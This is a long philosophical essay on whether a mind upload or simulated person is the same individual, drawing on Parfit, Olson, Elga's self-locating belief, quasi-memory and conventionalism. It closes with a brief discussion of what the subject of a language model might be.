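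Relation R is also partly a matter of degree, unlike identity. In 1971 Parfit suggested that people may be justified in not caring about themselves at some distant time if few psychological connections link the two times. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to live for a very long time as an upload. On its first day the upload would have nearly all of Ada's memories, plans and habits. After a thousand years an unbroken chain would still lead back to her, but there might be almost no direct connections left. If connectedness is a large part of what matters, Ada has a strong reason to care about the upload's first decades and very little reason to care about its last century. Her reason would weaken sooner if the upload's character changed, for instance if it redesigned itself and lost interest in her family and work.

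She could avoid this by saying that only continuity matters, since continuity does not weaken as the chain gets longer. She would then have to care just as much about a being far along the chain that shared none of her memories, aims or traits. But many people do seem to think this way about pain, at least. If you learned that someone was going to torture you at ninety, it would not comfort you much to hear that you would have forgotten most of your present life by then, because you would still think it was going to happen to *you*.

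### Identity as a further fact

That thought is hard to explain if identity consists only of continuities. Parfit (1982) calls the belief that identity is a further fact, which holds completely or not at all, the *Simple View*. He thinks most of us believe this, and that nearly everyone is strongly inclined to. On the rival *Complex View*, a person lasts much as a nation does, through various continuities that can hold to different degrees, and sometimes there is no answer to whether the same person or nation still exists.

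Parfit explains his reductive view with an example about trees. If you know where all the trees on a hill are, and somebody tells you that they form a copse, you learn something about the word "copse" but nothing more about the hill. Likewise, if Ada knew every fact about the upload's physical and psychological links with her, she would learn nothing more about what would happen by being told "it will be you". A believer in the further fact replies that Ada would still not know the only thing that mattered, which is whether the upload would be her.

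Parfit challenges this reply by imagining a series of operations, each of which simultaneously replaces a different proportion of his cells, from none to all, with exact duplicates. If identity is all or nothing, and full replacement would leave a mere replica, then somewhere in the series a few extra cells determine whether he or someone else wakes up. Nobody could find out where, because whoever woke up would believe that he was Parfit. Parfit thinks such a sharp boundary could exist only if there were something like an indivisible soul. He allows that such souls might have existed, but he sees no good evidence that they do.

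Parfit does not dismiss every hard question in this way. If a strange creature wriggles after an injury, he thinks there is a real difference between its being in pain and its being an insentient machine, even if we know all about its behaviour and neurophysiology. He could therefore take seriously whether Ada's upload is conscious, while regarding whether it is Ada as a question about language.

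On the further-fact view, there is a definite answer to whether Ada will wake up in the computer, but the quality of the scan doesn't determine it. If she is a soul, that soul might or might not move to the machine, and a perfect copy of her memories could belong to somebody else. If she were uploaded to machines in both Leeds and Lyon, her soul might end up in one of them for no reason. The view also sets no limit on what she could survive, so a badly botched upload might still be her. The uploads' own reports could not show whether she had survived.

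Science might conceivably help settle questions of identity. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares personal identity with fatherhood. Before modern genetics, if a woman had had several recent partners, a thoughtful person might have said that the father was simply whoever took on the role, and that no further fact could settle the matter. Then biologists discovered DNA and its role in inheritance. Kent thinks a future theory of consciousness might do something similar for identity. It might imply that a person can have only one successor, or that an ordinary computer running an emulation of someone's brain is not that person. He adds that perhaps no discovery could refute the psychological definition outright, since the concept of identity may be flexible enough to accommodate any discovery.

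This is a good reason for caution, but it gives the Simple View little support, because facts about DNA are ordinary physical facts. If physicists found some feature of Ada's brain that no scanner could copy, they would have found another kind of physical continuity, and Parfit could ask why that kind should matter so much.

### The uploader's dilemma

Most people who hope to upload want to avoid dying and to enjoy what comes afterwards. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that they rely on two incompatible views, and calls this a "philosophical bait-and-switch". To explain how they could survive through a scan, they say that a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which is the reductive view. But if Parfit is right about what follows from that view, their wish to be there themselves makes sense only if identity is a further fact.

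An uploader might accept the reductive view and still hold that identity matters. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but has never cared about solids with six square faces. When she learns that these are the same thing, she should start to value six-faced solids rather than stop valuing cubes. Sosa argues that we should likewise learn to value continuity that doesn't branch. Weir responds with the example of a collector who prizes amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is just violet quartz, he can reasonably lose interest. Weir's comparison seems to fit better for anyone who thought survival was something deeper than a set of continuities, as Parfit thinks most of us do. Sosa also has to treat a double upload as a disaster for the patient. Mark Johnston, who defends a similar position, avoids this by letting people extend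 their self-concern to both successors in bizarre cases, but Ada is deciding about just such a case.

Johnston has another argument, which he calls an Argument from Above, that even if the continuities don't matter in themselves, they may matter because they make it true that someone survives. Parfit replies with the case of a patient whose heart is still beating but who will never regain consciousness. If the heartbeat has no value in itself, he thinks, it can't gain value by entitling us to call the patient "alive". Johnston objects that this reasoning would leave nothing with value, since everything may consist in facts about particles, and particles don't matter in themselves. Parfit answers that his reasoning applies to a closer relation than the one between particles and everything else. Someone who knew all the continuities and understood the word "person" could work out who was who,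 but nobody could work out the facts about a person just from knowing how the particles in her body moved and what our words mean.

Lewis's theory of shared stages looks more promising, because it lets both people who shared Ada's earlier life survive a double upload. Weir repeats an objection that Parfit made. If the Lyon machine is wrecked soon after it starts, then on Lewis's theory one of the two people has died, although somebody psychologically continuous with her is alive in Leeds. So wanting such a successor is not the same as wanting to survive, and Lewis conceded the point.

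The uploader could instead accept the further fact and argue that a scan preserves it. The obvious argument to borrow is Chalmers's gradual replacement, which doesn't presuppose any theory of identity. Weir objects that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced with a Lego brick, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made wholly of Lego. Silicon circuits work, unlike Lego bricks, but he says it begs the question to assume that working parts preserve the person. His objection is stronger for those who believe in the further fact. Chalmers's argument relies on how incredible it would be for one small replacement to be fatal, but if identity is all or nothing, we should expect a sharp line somewhere.

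The remaining option is to give up on personal survival and want the upload for the sake of R, but Weir thinks few people will find this attractive. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles than leave behind a digital replica that wasn't him. He adds that anyone who does value the continuities should want to keep them as strong as possible, and so should avoid the radical improvements that transhumanists advertise.

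This solution requires conceding less than he suggests. If the reductive view is true, it also applies to people who are never scanned. Ada's selfish reason for taking her blood-pressure tablets is then only that somebody next year will be R-related to her. If a scan preserves R, she has the same kind of reason to want the upload. Both reasons may be weaker than she used to think, but that doesn't make uploading worse than staying alive in the usual way. She does have to give up the claim that death is a catastrophe from which uploading would rescue her, and much of the enthusiasm for uploading depends on that claim.

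### The kidnappers' offer

Olson expects defenders of uploading to fall back on a position like this one. The choice his imaginary kidnappers gave him, between torture for the upload and torture for the man with his body, tests it. If R is all that matters, he should be indifferent, because both victims would be fully R-related to him. But he would sacrifice the upload, and he suspects that if he were completely selfish, he wouldn't care about its welfare at all.

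Ada's scan would leave no human being behind, so her upload might have what matters even if an upload with a living biological rival would not. Olson knows of no philosopher who has held that a rival makes this difference, and he says that neither Parfit nor any of his critics has let what matters depend on what happens to other people. (Sosa's view, as Weir reports it, seems to be an exception.) If Olson is right to assume that he has no selfish reason to care about the upload while the man with his body is alive, he would not acquire one if somebody shot that man. Ada's destructive scan would then leave her with nobody to care about selfishly. Olson is not very confident of this, and allows that he may be wrong about his own interest.

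A follower of Parfit would say that he is. Parfit suspects that many of us have inconsistent beliefs about ourselves, rejecting souls on reflection but still feeling as if we had them. Anyone who half believed that only one of the two victims would really be *him* would react as Olson does. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, think Parfit would give the same sort of answer to people who would rather keep living in their old bodies than live as robots or software.

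The follower might also ask Olson to describe the choice without the word "me". Both victims will remember the kidnapping and suffer equally, one in the old tissue and the other in circuits that do the same work. Is that difference important in itself? Parfit asks a similar question about an operation that would cure his paralysis by grafting his head onto his twin brother's body. He can't see why it should matter whose heart pumps the blood to his brain, and he concludes that he should accept the operation even if the resulting person would not be him.

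But the graft keeps his brain, so Olson can agree about the heart and still say that the old tissue matters when it is what thinks and feels. He could even grant that identity is not what matters and say that the brain is. Parfit's method is to ask whether the brain matters in itself, but that doesn't show that the answer is no. The comparison with artificial eyes may not persuade Olson either, since the person who looks through them still has her own brain. If he is right, a patient could lose everything that matters even if the scan is perfect, while the triplet whose brain the surgeons divided loses almost nothing.

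### Parfit and digital replicas

Relation R comes in degrees, so it might hold weakly between a person and something much cruder than an emulation. Karpus and Strasser apply it to chatbots and avatars that engineers build from the data someone leaves behind. They read Parfit as allowing R to have any cause, and they go further than he does by proposing that personhood itself can extend by degrees. On their view, a replica with someone's entire psychology would extend that person almost completely, while a less complete one might carry only a "sliver" of that person.

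Their main example of a weak replica is a "zombie" replica, which uses a person's beliefs and preferences to act as she would but has no experiences. Strasser and several colleagues had earlier built something similar with Dennett's consent, by training GPT-3, a large language model, on his writings. Philosophers who knew his work had difficulty telling its answers from his, and people who weren't philosophers did no better than chance. The researchers deleted the model after his death, as they had agreed with him.

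Karpus and Strasser do not decide whether such a system extends anyone. If psychological connections require conscious experience, it doesn't, although it may still pass someone's convictions on to the people who talk to it, as a book can. If they don't require experience, a sliver of the person is in the machine. Karpus and Strasser admit that this may sound "bonkers", since by similar reasoning slivers of Jesus and Muhammad exist in their followers. They say one could reject the starting point for that reason, or accept the conclusion and add that a sliver is far too little to be a person. After Parfit gave up the further fact, he felt less cut off from other people and less troubled by death, because some connections between his experiences and later ones would outlast him.

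Slivers may fairly describe how someone's influence lasts, but they have little to do with Ada's concern about her scan. She wants to know whether she should fear the upload's pains and look forward to its pleasures as she would her own. A replica without experiences has neither, however many of her opinions it repeats, so she has no reason to fear what the kidnappers might do to it. R can explain why survival matters to her only if it links her to later experiences, and a chatbot that has none cannot have that link even to a small degree.

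## What an upload learns from knowing it is software

When Ada's upload asks whether it is Ada, it can consider its feeling of certainty that it is and its knowledge that it woke up as software after a scan. A good scan copies Ada's sense of who she is along with her memories and her temper. The upload would therefore feel equally certain whether it was Ada or somebody new, so its certainty doesn't help settle the question, even though nobody else knows its mind so well.

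Gäb thinks there would be a definite fact about whether a patient's experiences continue after an upload. If they do, the patient will wake up. If they don't, the patient won't be there to notice, but somebody with the same memories will still wake up and say that the procedure worked, so no patient could ever report that it had failed.

### How much the conviction proves

Bayes's rule is the standard way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. The change depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a technician starts with a probability of 0.4 that a faithful upload of Ada is Ada. The upload then says, sincerely, that it is. It was bound to be convinced in either case, so both probabilities are 1, and so is the ratio:

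(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4

The technician should be exactly as confident as before. This holds even if some faithful uploads wake up confused, as long as confusion is equally likely whoever they are. If nine in ten are convinced, the probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54), which is still 0.4. The upload can do the same calculation about itself and get the same answer.

The upload's conviction is some evidence that it is Ada if the scan may have gone wrong. Suppose the technician's 0.4 combines an 80 per cent chance that the scan is good with a 50 per cent chance that a good scan preserves a person. A bad scan never preserves a person, and it produces a convinced upload only a quarter of the time. Once the upload says that it is Ada, the probability that the scan was good rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.94, and the probability that the upload is Ada rises to about 0.47. However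 many tests of memory and character the upload then passes, the probability that it is Ada can't go above 0.5, because the tests have no bearing on whether good scans preserve people.

A defender of the upload might object that it has more to go on than a feeling. If it is Ada, it really remembers signing the consent form, and so knows that it signed. Timothy Williamson ties a person's evidence to what she knows, and Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, points out that on such a view two people with indistinguishable experiences may have different evidence. The upload's evidence might then include the fact that it signed the form, which would settle the matter, while a mere replica would lack that evidence. Even if so, this doesn't help the upload find out which of the two it is, or help the technician, who hears the same words in both cases. People can also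 lose knowledge when they learn of a serious chance that they are mistaken, and the upload learns of such a chance when it hears about the scan.

*The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Wiley, 2019) uses a story to illustrate how weak conviction is as evidence of who one is. Patients have recovered after near-drowning in icy water cooled them to about 13°C, a temperature at which, Wiley says, the brain shows no measurable activity. Suppose people believe that a minimal stream of consciousness persists until the body cools to 12°C, and that anyone revived from that temperature is a copy. According to the hospital's records, Alice got that cold and Bob did not. Alice accepts that she came into existence after the accident and that her memories of earlier years are false. Decades later, somebody discovers that both readings were wrong. It was Bob who had cooled to 12°C, and neither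 of them had ever noticed anything amiss.

Wiley concludes that the supposed stream has no effect on the world and that we should stop believing in it. The story shows that Alice and Bob's convictions followed the hospital's paperwork and would have done so whatever the truth was, but that doesn't establish that there was no truth for them to miss. If a mint strikes two identical coins and mixes them up, one of them still came first, even if nobody can ever tell which. Wiley can reply that we already understand what it is for one coin to come first, whereas believers in the stream have not explained what it would be for Bob to be a copy. It is fair to ask them for that explanation. If they can't provide it, one reason for thinking that Bob died disappears, though an animalist or a believer in souls might have others.

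### Living with friends who have uploaded

The same calculation applies to Chalmers's prediction that living with gradual uploads will convince most people that their friends have survived, and that the remaining doubters will seem slightly ridiculous. A thousand friends' reports are no better evidence of survival than one, since a likelihood ratio of 1 multiplied by itself a thousand times is still 1. They would be good evidence that artificial neurons work, so anyone who had doubted survival only because they thought, as Wang does, that no device could replace a neuron would have to reconsider. But the reports would be irrelevant to anyone who had doubted it because they thought Ada was an animal.

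Chalmers makes a similar prediction about consciousness and supports it with an argument. If Ada's experience faded as silicon replaced her neurons, she would still insist that she saw vivid colours when she saw hardly any. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. No similar argument is available for identity, because a new person with Ada's memories could be right about everything it was currently experiencing and wrong only about whose past it remembered.

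### Not knowing which successor one is

An upload may also be uncertain whether she is an upload. Suppose the scan leaves Ada unharmed, and the laboratory starts *n* uploads of her in simulated recovery rooms that look and feel exactly like the real one. Ada knew the plan beforehand. Someone now wakes up with her eyes closed. She knows how many people are waking and what kind of room each is in, but not which of them she is.

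Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, defends a rule for such cases. He calls a possible world together with one person and one time in it a *centered world*, which amounts to a complete description of someone's predicament. Two centered worlds are *similar* if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres are in states that they could not tell apart. Elga's principle of indifference is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence, meaning an equal degree of belief. Here there are *n* + 1 of them, so whoever wakes should give a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) to being the human. With one upload that is a half, and with nine it is a tenth. (Because the principle compares only people in the same world, it gives nobody a reason to worry about duplicates who merely might have existed.)

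The waking woman may object that she clearly remembers being born in a hospital, not in a computer. Elga answers with the example of O'Leary, a man spending the night in the locked trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't conclude that it is one o'clock, since he would remember none at two either. In the same way, the woman can't conclude from her memories that she was born in a hospital, since she knows that all *n* + 1 people remember Ada's childhood.

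Elga tries to prove his principle with a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. Researchers toss it while a man called Al is asleep, and duplicate him whatever the result. Elga argues that when Al wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
2. It should still be 10 per cent on the assumption that he is Al.
3. It should also be 10 per cent on the assumption that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

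Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al. The first two claims make the coin irrelevant to who he is, so his credence in "heads and Al" is 0.1*a* and his credence in "tails and duplicate" is 0.9(1 − *a*). The third claim requires 0.1*a* to be a tenth of the sum of these two credences, which holds only if *a* is a half.

To support the third claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two men wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. He says the man who wakes has learned nothing about the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, think this assumes what Elga wants to prove. If the man had been 90 per cent confident that he would be Al, waking would raise his credence in heads from 10 per cent to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 per cent. It stays at 10 per cent only if he already thought the two possibilities equally likely. Elga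 told them that he finds the third claim credible in its own right. They do not, but they regard equal credences as a reasonable default when nothing favours one candidate over another.

Weatherson doubts even this, because a known chance, such as the coin's, justifies an exact number, but having no idea who one is may not. He also points out that with infinitely many duplicates, each would have to get a credence of zero, although the credences ought to add up to 1. Only the first problem can arise in a laboratory with a finite number of machines, and someone who takes it seriously might adopt a range of credences instead of exactly 1/(*n* + 1).

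Elga is uneasy about one consequence. In his main example, the defenders of Earth tell Dr Evil that they have made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Since Dr Evil can't tell which one he is, he ought to surrender. But he could have protected himself by preparing hundreds of brains in his own state of mind and arranging torture for any that surrendered, and his enemies could have responded by preparing thousands more. Similarly, a laboratory could make a waking patient almost certain that she was software just by telling her truthfully that it was running more copies of her.

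When she opens her eyes and reads the notice "You are software", she learns that she isn't the human. If there are several uploads, she may still not know which of them she is, but a number on the notice would settle that. Even then she could wonder whether she is Ada. Elga's examples assume that the duplicate's memories of being Al or Dr Evil are misleading, but people disagree about whether an upload's memories of being Ada are. Two philosophers could agree on how many successors there are and what each one is made of, and still disagree about whether any of the uploads is Ada.

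The two uncertainties can affect each other. Suppose there is one upload, and the waking woman has a credence of 0.6 that only the person with the old body is Ada and 0.4 that both successors continue Ada's life equally. Before she opens her eyes, her credence that she continues Ada's life should be 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × 1, or 0.7. When she learns that she is software, it drops to 0.4, because she has ruled out being the human. Her confidence in the two theories hasn't changed, since she was equally likely to be software on either. After a destructive scan, there is no human successor for her to be, so her credence is 0.4 both before and after she reads the notice.

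### Recalling what someone did

An upload that doesn't know whether it is Ada can still talk about the past in terms of quasi-memory, which Shoemaker (1970) describes in *Persons and Their Pasts*. To remember an event, you must have been aware of it when it happened, whereas quasi-memory requires only that *somebody* was. Your memory of John shouting at a demonstration may be accurate even if the man was John's double. But if you accurately remember shouting yourself, you can't have mistaken somebody else for the person who shouted, and Shoemaker connects this with the requirement that whoever remembers an event was aware of it at the time.

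Shoemaker says that in the actual world every quasi-memory is a memory, so nobody needs to ask whose experience they are recalling. If some quasi-memories were not memories, people could sensibly ask this and use a criterion of personal identity to find the answer. Ada's upload can sensibly ask it once it knows how it got its memories. It can say, "Someone signed this form, and I recall signing it from the inside." *A Defence of Quasi-Memory* (2006) explains that a quasi-memory of doing something lets you infer that somebody did it, but not that you did. Elga gives the example of a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. If you knew about the transplant, you could be confident that someone had once held such a bear and that it wasn't you.

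The upload therefore loses very little knowledge of the past by being careful about who it is. It can tell Ada's husband where the spare key is, and it can say what her brother shouted during their quarrel. (Cal can't say even this much, because nobody ever lived through what he seems to remember.)

Morgan, in *Memory without identity*, thinks Shoemaker's cases show much less about memory than philosophers have supposed. He compares them with a person who mistakes an itch for pain, when the itch was caused by someone else's pain. Nobody infers from this that whenever we judge "I am in pain", we rely on a belief that we are the person whose pain caused the impression. Morgan argues that ordinary memory doesn't rely on such a belief either. You would stop claiming to have been on a ship if you came to doubt that the memory derived from your own past, but this doesn't show that your claim relied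 on a belief about the memory's origin. By that test, almost all judgements would rely on a belief about their origin, because you would withdraw almost any judgement about a thing if you doubted that the thing had led you to make it.

Even if Morgan is right about ordinary memory, the upload can keep its cautious way of speaking. A person who knew that a neighbour's pain caused her itches could tell from an itch that somebody was in pain. The upload can likewise tell from its recollections what happened to Ada, because it knows that a scanner copied them from her brain. It would base the claim "someone signed" partly on the recollection and partly on its knowledge of the scan.

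Ulatowski (2026), in *Do digital immortals dream of offline afterlives?*, doubts that a digital mind could understand such recollections. Ada's memories are of an embodied life, including weddings and what she had for breakfast, and he argues that a digital replica could not conceive of what it is like to be an embodied mortal. This seems too strong if the emulation is accurate. Someone who goes blind at forty can still know what red looks like because she remembers it. Similarly, if the upload is conscious and remembers the taste of Ada's toast as she did, it has the same kind of access to a life it no longer leads. Ulatowski would need to show that no emulation could preserve those memories, which is an objection to the scan, not to quasi-memory.

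### When attitudes help to make someone who she is

The discussion so far has treated identity as independent of the upload's conviction that it is Ada. On some theories, though, attitudes and practices partly determine who someone is. The conviction would then help make the upload Ada, much as votes help make a candidate the winner. We would still learn nothing new from hearing the upload express it, because a faithful scan was certain to produce it. But it would matter a good deal if the upload, or the people around it, stopped believing that it was Ada.

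*Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) argues that personal identity is in large part a social construction, in two senses. Society *causally* constructs a wristwatch, because people make it, but it would remain a wristwatch if they all disappeared. Society *constitutively* constructs a prime minister, because nobody can hold that office unless people continue to accept the procedures for filling it. Bamford and Danaher think that our sense of being a continuing self is mainly causally constructed, and that our identity in other people's eyes is mainly constitutively constructed.

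Bamford and Danaher's chief example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists recognised the present one at the age of two as the reincarnation of his predecessor. The traditional signs include a child giving a reliable account of his previous life and picking out his predecessor's possessions. The predecessor's disciples then raise the child in that role, and he learns about the earlier life by word of mouth. Bamford and Danaher use the case to show how a society can sustain one identity through a series of bodies, without asking readers to believe in reincarnation. They expect the success of uploading to depend similarly on whether people are willing to believe in it.

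Bamford and Danaher also compare two men with severe amnesia. Scott Bolzan's family helped him resume his former life, whereas Benjaman Kyle had nobody to tell him who he had been and had to build a new identity. The comparison shows how much our sense of ourselves depends on other people, but it doesn't show that Kyle became someone else. When genetic genealogists worked out his original name in 2015, they discovered who he had been all along. Bamford and Danaher use "personal identity" for all the concepts and memories about a person, including those in other people's heads. They accept that it can keep developing after the person dies, as her acquaintances talk about her. Ada could have that sort of identity for centuries without ever waking up.

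Bamford and Danaher disagree about how far their theory goes. Bamford thinks there are only beliefs about who someone is, with no objective truth behind them. Danaher suspects this leaves something out. He thinks a hermit who has lived alone since birth would have some identity, though a much poorer one than people who want to upload have in mind. Bamford replies that the hermit's conception of himself is enough.

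*Conventionalists* such as David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller address survival more directly. They hold that conventions are part of what makes up a person, including some in the person's own habits of planning and concern. We overlook these conventions in everyday life because everyone agrees about them. In the puzzle cases they are unsettled, so what a person can survive is unsettled too. If they are right, Chalmers's prediction could be partly self-fulfilling, because people survive gradual uploading once their community treats the uploads as the same people and its members plan their lives accordingly.

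Suppose that Ada's upload has read Olson, concludes that Ada died in the scanner, and asks the technicians to call it Vera. Its memories, plans and temper are still Ada's. Its conclusion is no better as evidence than the usual conviction that the upload is Ada, because Ada might have reasoned the same way on learning that she was software. (If the upload had woken up with no sense that Ada's memories were its own, that would suggest a bad scan.) On the Wide version of the psychological view, Vera is Ada and has made a mistake. If the upload's own attitudes decide whether it is Ada, its rejection makes itself correct, and Ada's survival depends on whether the upload accepts Olson's argument. If Ada's attitudes before the scan decide it instead, she could apparently survive anything she confidently expected to survive. A conventionalist does better to say that the conventions belong to a whole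 community and apply only where there is already enough continuity, so that one upload's dissent doesn't affect whether Ada survived.

Suppose the upload insists it is Ada, but her husband and brother hold a funeral and refuse to speak to it. Bamford and Danaher expect people to believe such a claim more easily when there is no long gap, the new body resembles the old one and the changes are gradual, so a family might well react this way to a voice from a computer ten years after the scan. On Bamford and Danaher's account, the upload would keep much of Ada's sense of herself but lose her place in the family. This describes its situation well but leaves open whether the family is right. A sailor whose relatives give him up for lost and bury an empty coffin is still alive, whether or not they later recognise him.

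A conventionalist can explain the difference. The sailor's relatives share the general convention that a man lives as long as his body does, and they misapplied it because they didn't know where his body was. Ada's family has no settled convention about uploads to misapply. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) found in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* that even people who work on preserving bodies for future revival disagree about whether an emulation would really revive anyone. So the family and the upload may both be trying to establish a convention, and neither is right until one of them succeeds.

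This makes conventionalism more plausible, but it is hard to see how it could answer the question that worried Ada before the scan. Suppose her town votes to count uploads as the people they came from. If she was afraid before the vote that the upload's experiences would not be hers, the vote doesn't obviously give her a reason to stop being afraid. A conventionalist will say that her fear is one of the attitudes that make up the convention, and that there is no further fact for it to be about. Someone who already agrees with Parfit can accept this, and may even find it a relief, but someone who believes in a further fact will think the town has only decided what to call the upload.

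## What continuity means for a simulated person with no biological origin

Of the three, only Ada's upload might be a particular person who lived before the program ran. Ben grew up in a simulation and Cal started last week with an invented past, so neither has to wonder whether he survived a scan. This difference affects what each of the three should believe about the past, but it has little effect on what each can survive in future.

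### Real memories and invented ones

Ben remembers falling off a wall and breaking his wrist when he was nine. Both the wall and his wrist were simulated. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects that have effects and exist independently of the people who perceive them, so what happens in virtual reality really happens. On this view, Ben really fell, his wrist really hurt, and the fall caused his memory of it.

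If Ben found out about the simulation only today, he would learn something surprising about what walls and wrists are made of, but he wouldn't have to give up his belief that he fell. Chalmers holds that people in a perfect simulation, which reproduces a whole universe very accurately, have mostly true beliefs. The machines in *The Matrix* may intend to deceive people about whether there are tables, but he says they have made a philosophical mistake if they think they have succeeded.

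Ben's memories of other people are less secure. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that the simulation hypothesis threatens our knowledge of other minds, since a simulation might contain figures that behave like people but have no minds. Chalmers doubts that anything could behave convincingly like a human without being conscious, and adds that even if something could, this would cast more doubt on other minds than on the physical world. If Ben's father were such a figure, he would still have carried Ben to the doctor, but Ben would be wrong to think he was frightened.

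Someone could also have a past that is partly invented. Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation that contains a single city. Anyone who travels beyond the edge stops existing, and later reappears with false memories of having been elsewhere. If Ben lived there, he would have had a real childhood but false memories of a fortnight in Portugal. Chalmers's point that fake memories have to come from somewhere applies here too, so the simulators might have to simulate Portugal to produce Ben's memories of it.

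Cal's entire past is invented. His apparent memories are not even quasi-memories, because nobody had the experiences. On the psychological view, the chain leading back from Cal today ends when his makers started him. The writer who made up his past is not an earlier stage of Cal, since he has none of her plans and doesn't remember writing anything. If she took the divorce he seems to remember from her own life, that one memory would have a real event behind it, but a single borrowed memory is far too little to make Cal the writer.

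Some of what Cal seems to have learned is real. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, uses "memory" broadly, as some neuroscientists do, to include *declarative* memories of facts and events, *procedural* memories of how to react and do things, and *perceptual* memories that let us recognise what we see. Cal's declarative memories of his own life are false. But if he can tie a bowline and tell a cod from a haddock, those abilities are as real as if a fisherman had taught him, even though he is wrong about how he got them. His bitterness about the divorce is also a real feeling, although the former wife he remembers never existed.

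Cal finds out that his past is invented only when he learns that his makers started him last week and wrote his memories. Learning that he is software isn't enough to tell him this, because Ben is also software and his childhood was real. When Ada's upload learns that it is software, it has no reason to think that the quarrel with her brother never happened, but it does have a reason to ask whether it is the person who quarrelled with him.

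| | Ada's upload | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an earlier biological person it could be? | Yes, Ada | No | No |
| Are the memories of real experiences? | Yes: Ada's before the scan, the upload's own since | Yes, his own | Only the memories formed since last week |
| What carries the self forward? | Whatever links the program's later states to its earlier ones | The same | The same |
| What does learning "I am software" overturn? | The assumption that the remembered life was certainly its own | Beliefs about what he and his world are made of | The same beliefs as Ben's; his past goes only when he learns how he was made |

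### The same question about tomorrow

Let U0 be the upload at its first moment and U1 the upload a day later. Whether Ada is U0 and whether U0 is U1 are separate questions of identity. The first is about the scan. The second is about what happens after it, and depends on the program, the hardware and what the operators do overnight. The first question has no counterpart for Ben and Cal, but the second has an exact one. If all three run on the same kind of machine and get the same treatment overnight, it would be very odd if two of them lasted until morning and the third didn't.

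The two answers can differ. Olson thinks Ada is not U0, but he could still allow that the new person lives for centuries. Someone else might think Ada survived the scan and died the next day when the data centre burned down. The questions are connected only by the transitivity of identity, so the upload needs a favourable answer to both to carry on *as Ada*, while Ben and Cal need only one.

Even theories that let a rival affect survival apply the same rule to the upload and to Ben, although the upload is exposed to more kinds of rival. On the closest-continuer theory, for example, whether the upload is still Ada in thirty years may depend on whether somebody revives her preserved brain, and Ben's survival may depend on whether somebody starts a second copy of his file.

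A better objection is that Ben has a past too. His operators have probably moved him to new computers several times since he was nine. If each move ended one life and began another, somebody else broke that wrist, and Ben is as mistaken about his childhood as Olson thinks the upload is about Ada's. The objection is correct, but this doubt comes from how the operators have run Ben, not from his origin, and it is the same doubt as whether he would survive a move tomorrow.

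The theories about whether Ada survives her scan apply a little differently to Ben. The Wide version of the psychological view treats him as it treats Ada, so a reliable copy is enough if there is no branching. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, and it isn't obvious what is normal for Ben, who has never had a biological brain. Someone who has always been software might normally keep his psychology because a computer writes his state to storage and reads it back. A Narrow theorist could therefore accept a file transfer for Ben while rejecting a scan for Ada. But if the theorist agrees with Weber that mental hardware has to continue, Ben is at risk whenever his operators replace a server.

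Animalism doesn't apply directly to Ben, because he isn't an animal. An animalist can hold that Ben survives a transfer to another computer even though Ada could never have survived a transfer into one, since things of different kinds may persist under different conditions. But Olson's more general principle, that a material thing can't survive losing all its matter at once, does apply to Ben if he is a material thing, such as a computer or part of one. In that case, he wouldn't survive the transfer.

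On the pattern view, all three continue wherever their patterns run. Strangely, if a person is a pattern that many things can have, then Cal arguably existed before his pattern began to run last week, because his makers already had his file.

### Which thing on the computer is Ben

What Ben can survive depends on whether he is the machine, the program stored on it, or this particular run of the program. Nobody has to make the corresponding choice in an ordinary human life, because a brain, its organisation and its activity stay together.

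Philosophers have recently had to choose among such candidates for large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. One candidate is the model itself, an architecture together with the numerical *weights* that training has produced. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects both the abstract model and the hardware in favour of a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, which he calls a thread. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain his objections in *Where is the Mind?* The model doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones, and the hardware may change from step to step, with successive steps running in New York, Texas and California. Jonathan Birch thinks that too little connects one step with the next for any subject to last through a conversation. Beckmann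 and Butlin reply that much more passes between steps than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate streams of internal information. They favour the running instance, meaning one model's part in one conversation, but they also take seriously two views on which the subject depends partly on the *persona*, or character, that the model adopts. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that ordinary users feel able to recognise the model Claude from its behaviour without having settled these questions.

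Ben is easier to identify than a language model in one respect. A language model's weights stay fixed while it talks to many people, whereas Ben's simulated synapses change whenever he learns something. As long as his operators run only one copy of him at a time, we pick out the same person whether we go by his program or by his history.

Identifying Ben with his hardware raises the same problem. The machine that runs him may also run his parents, and if each of them is that machine, then all three are the same person. Defining Ben as whatever hardware is running him at the moment doesn't explain who he is either, because we have to know which processes are his before we can pick out the hardware.

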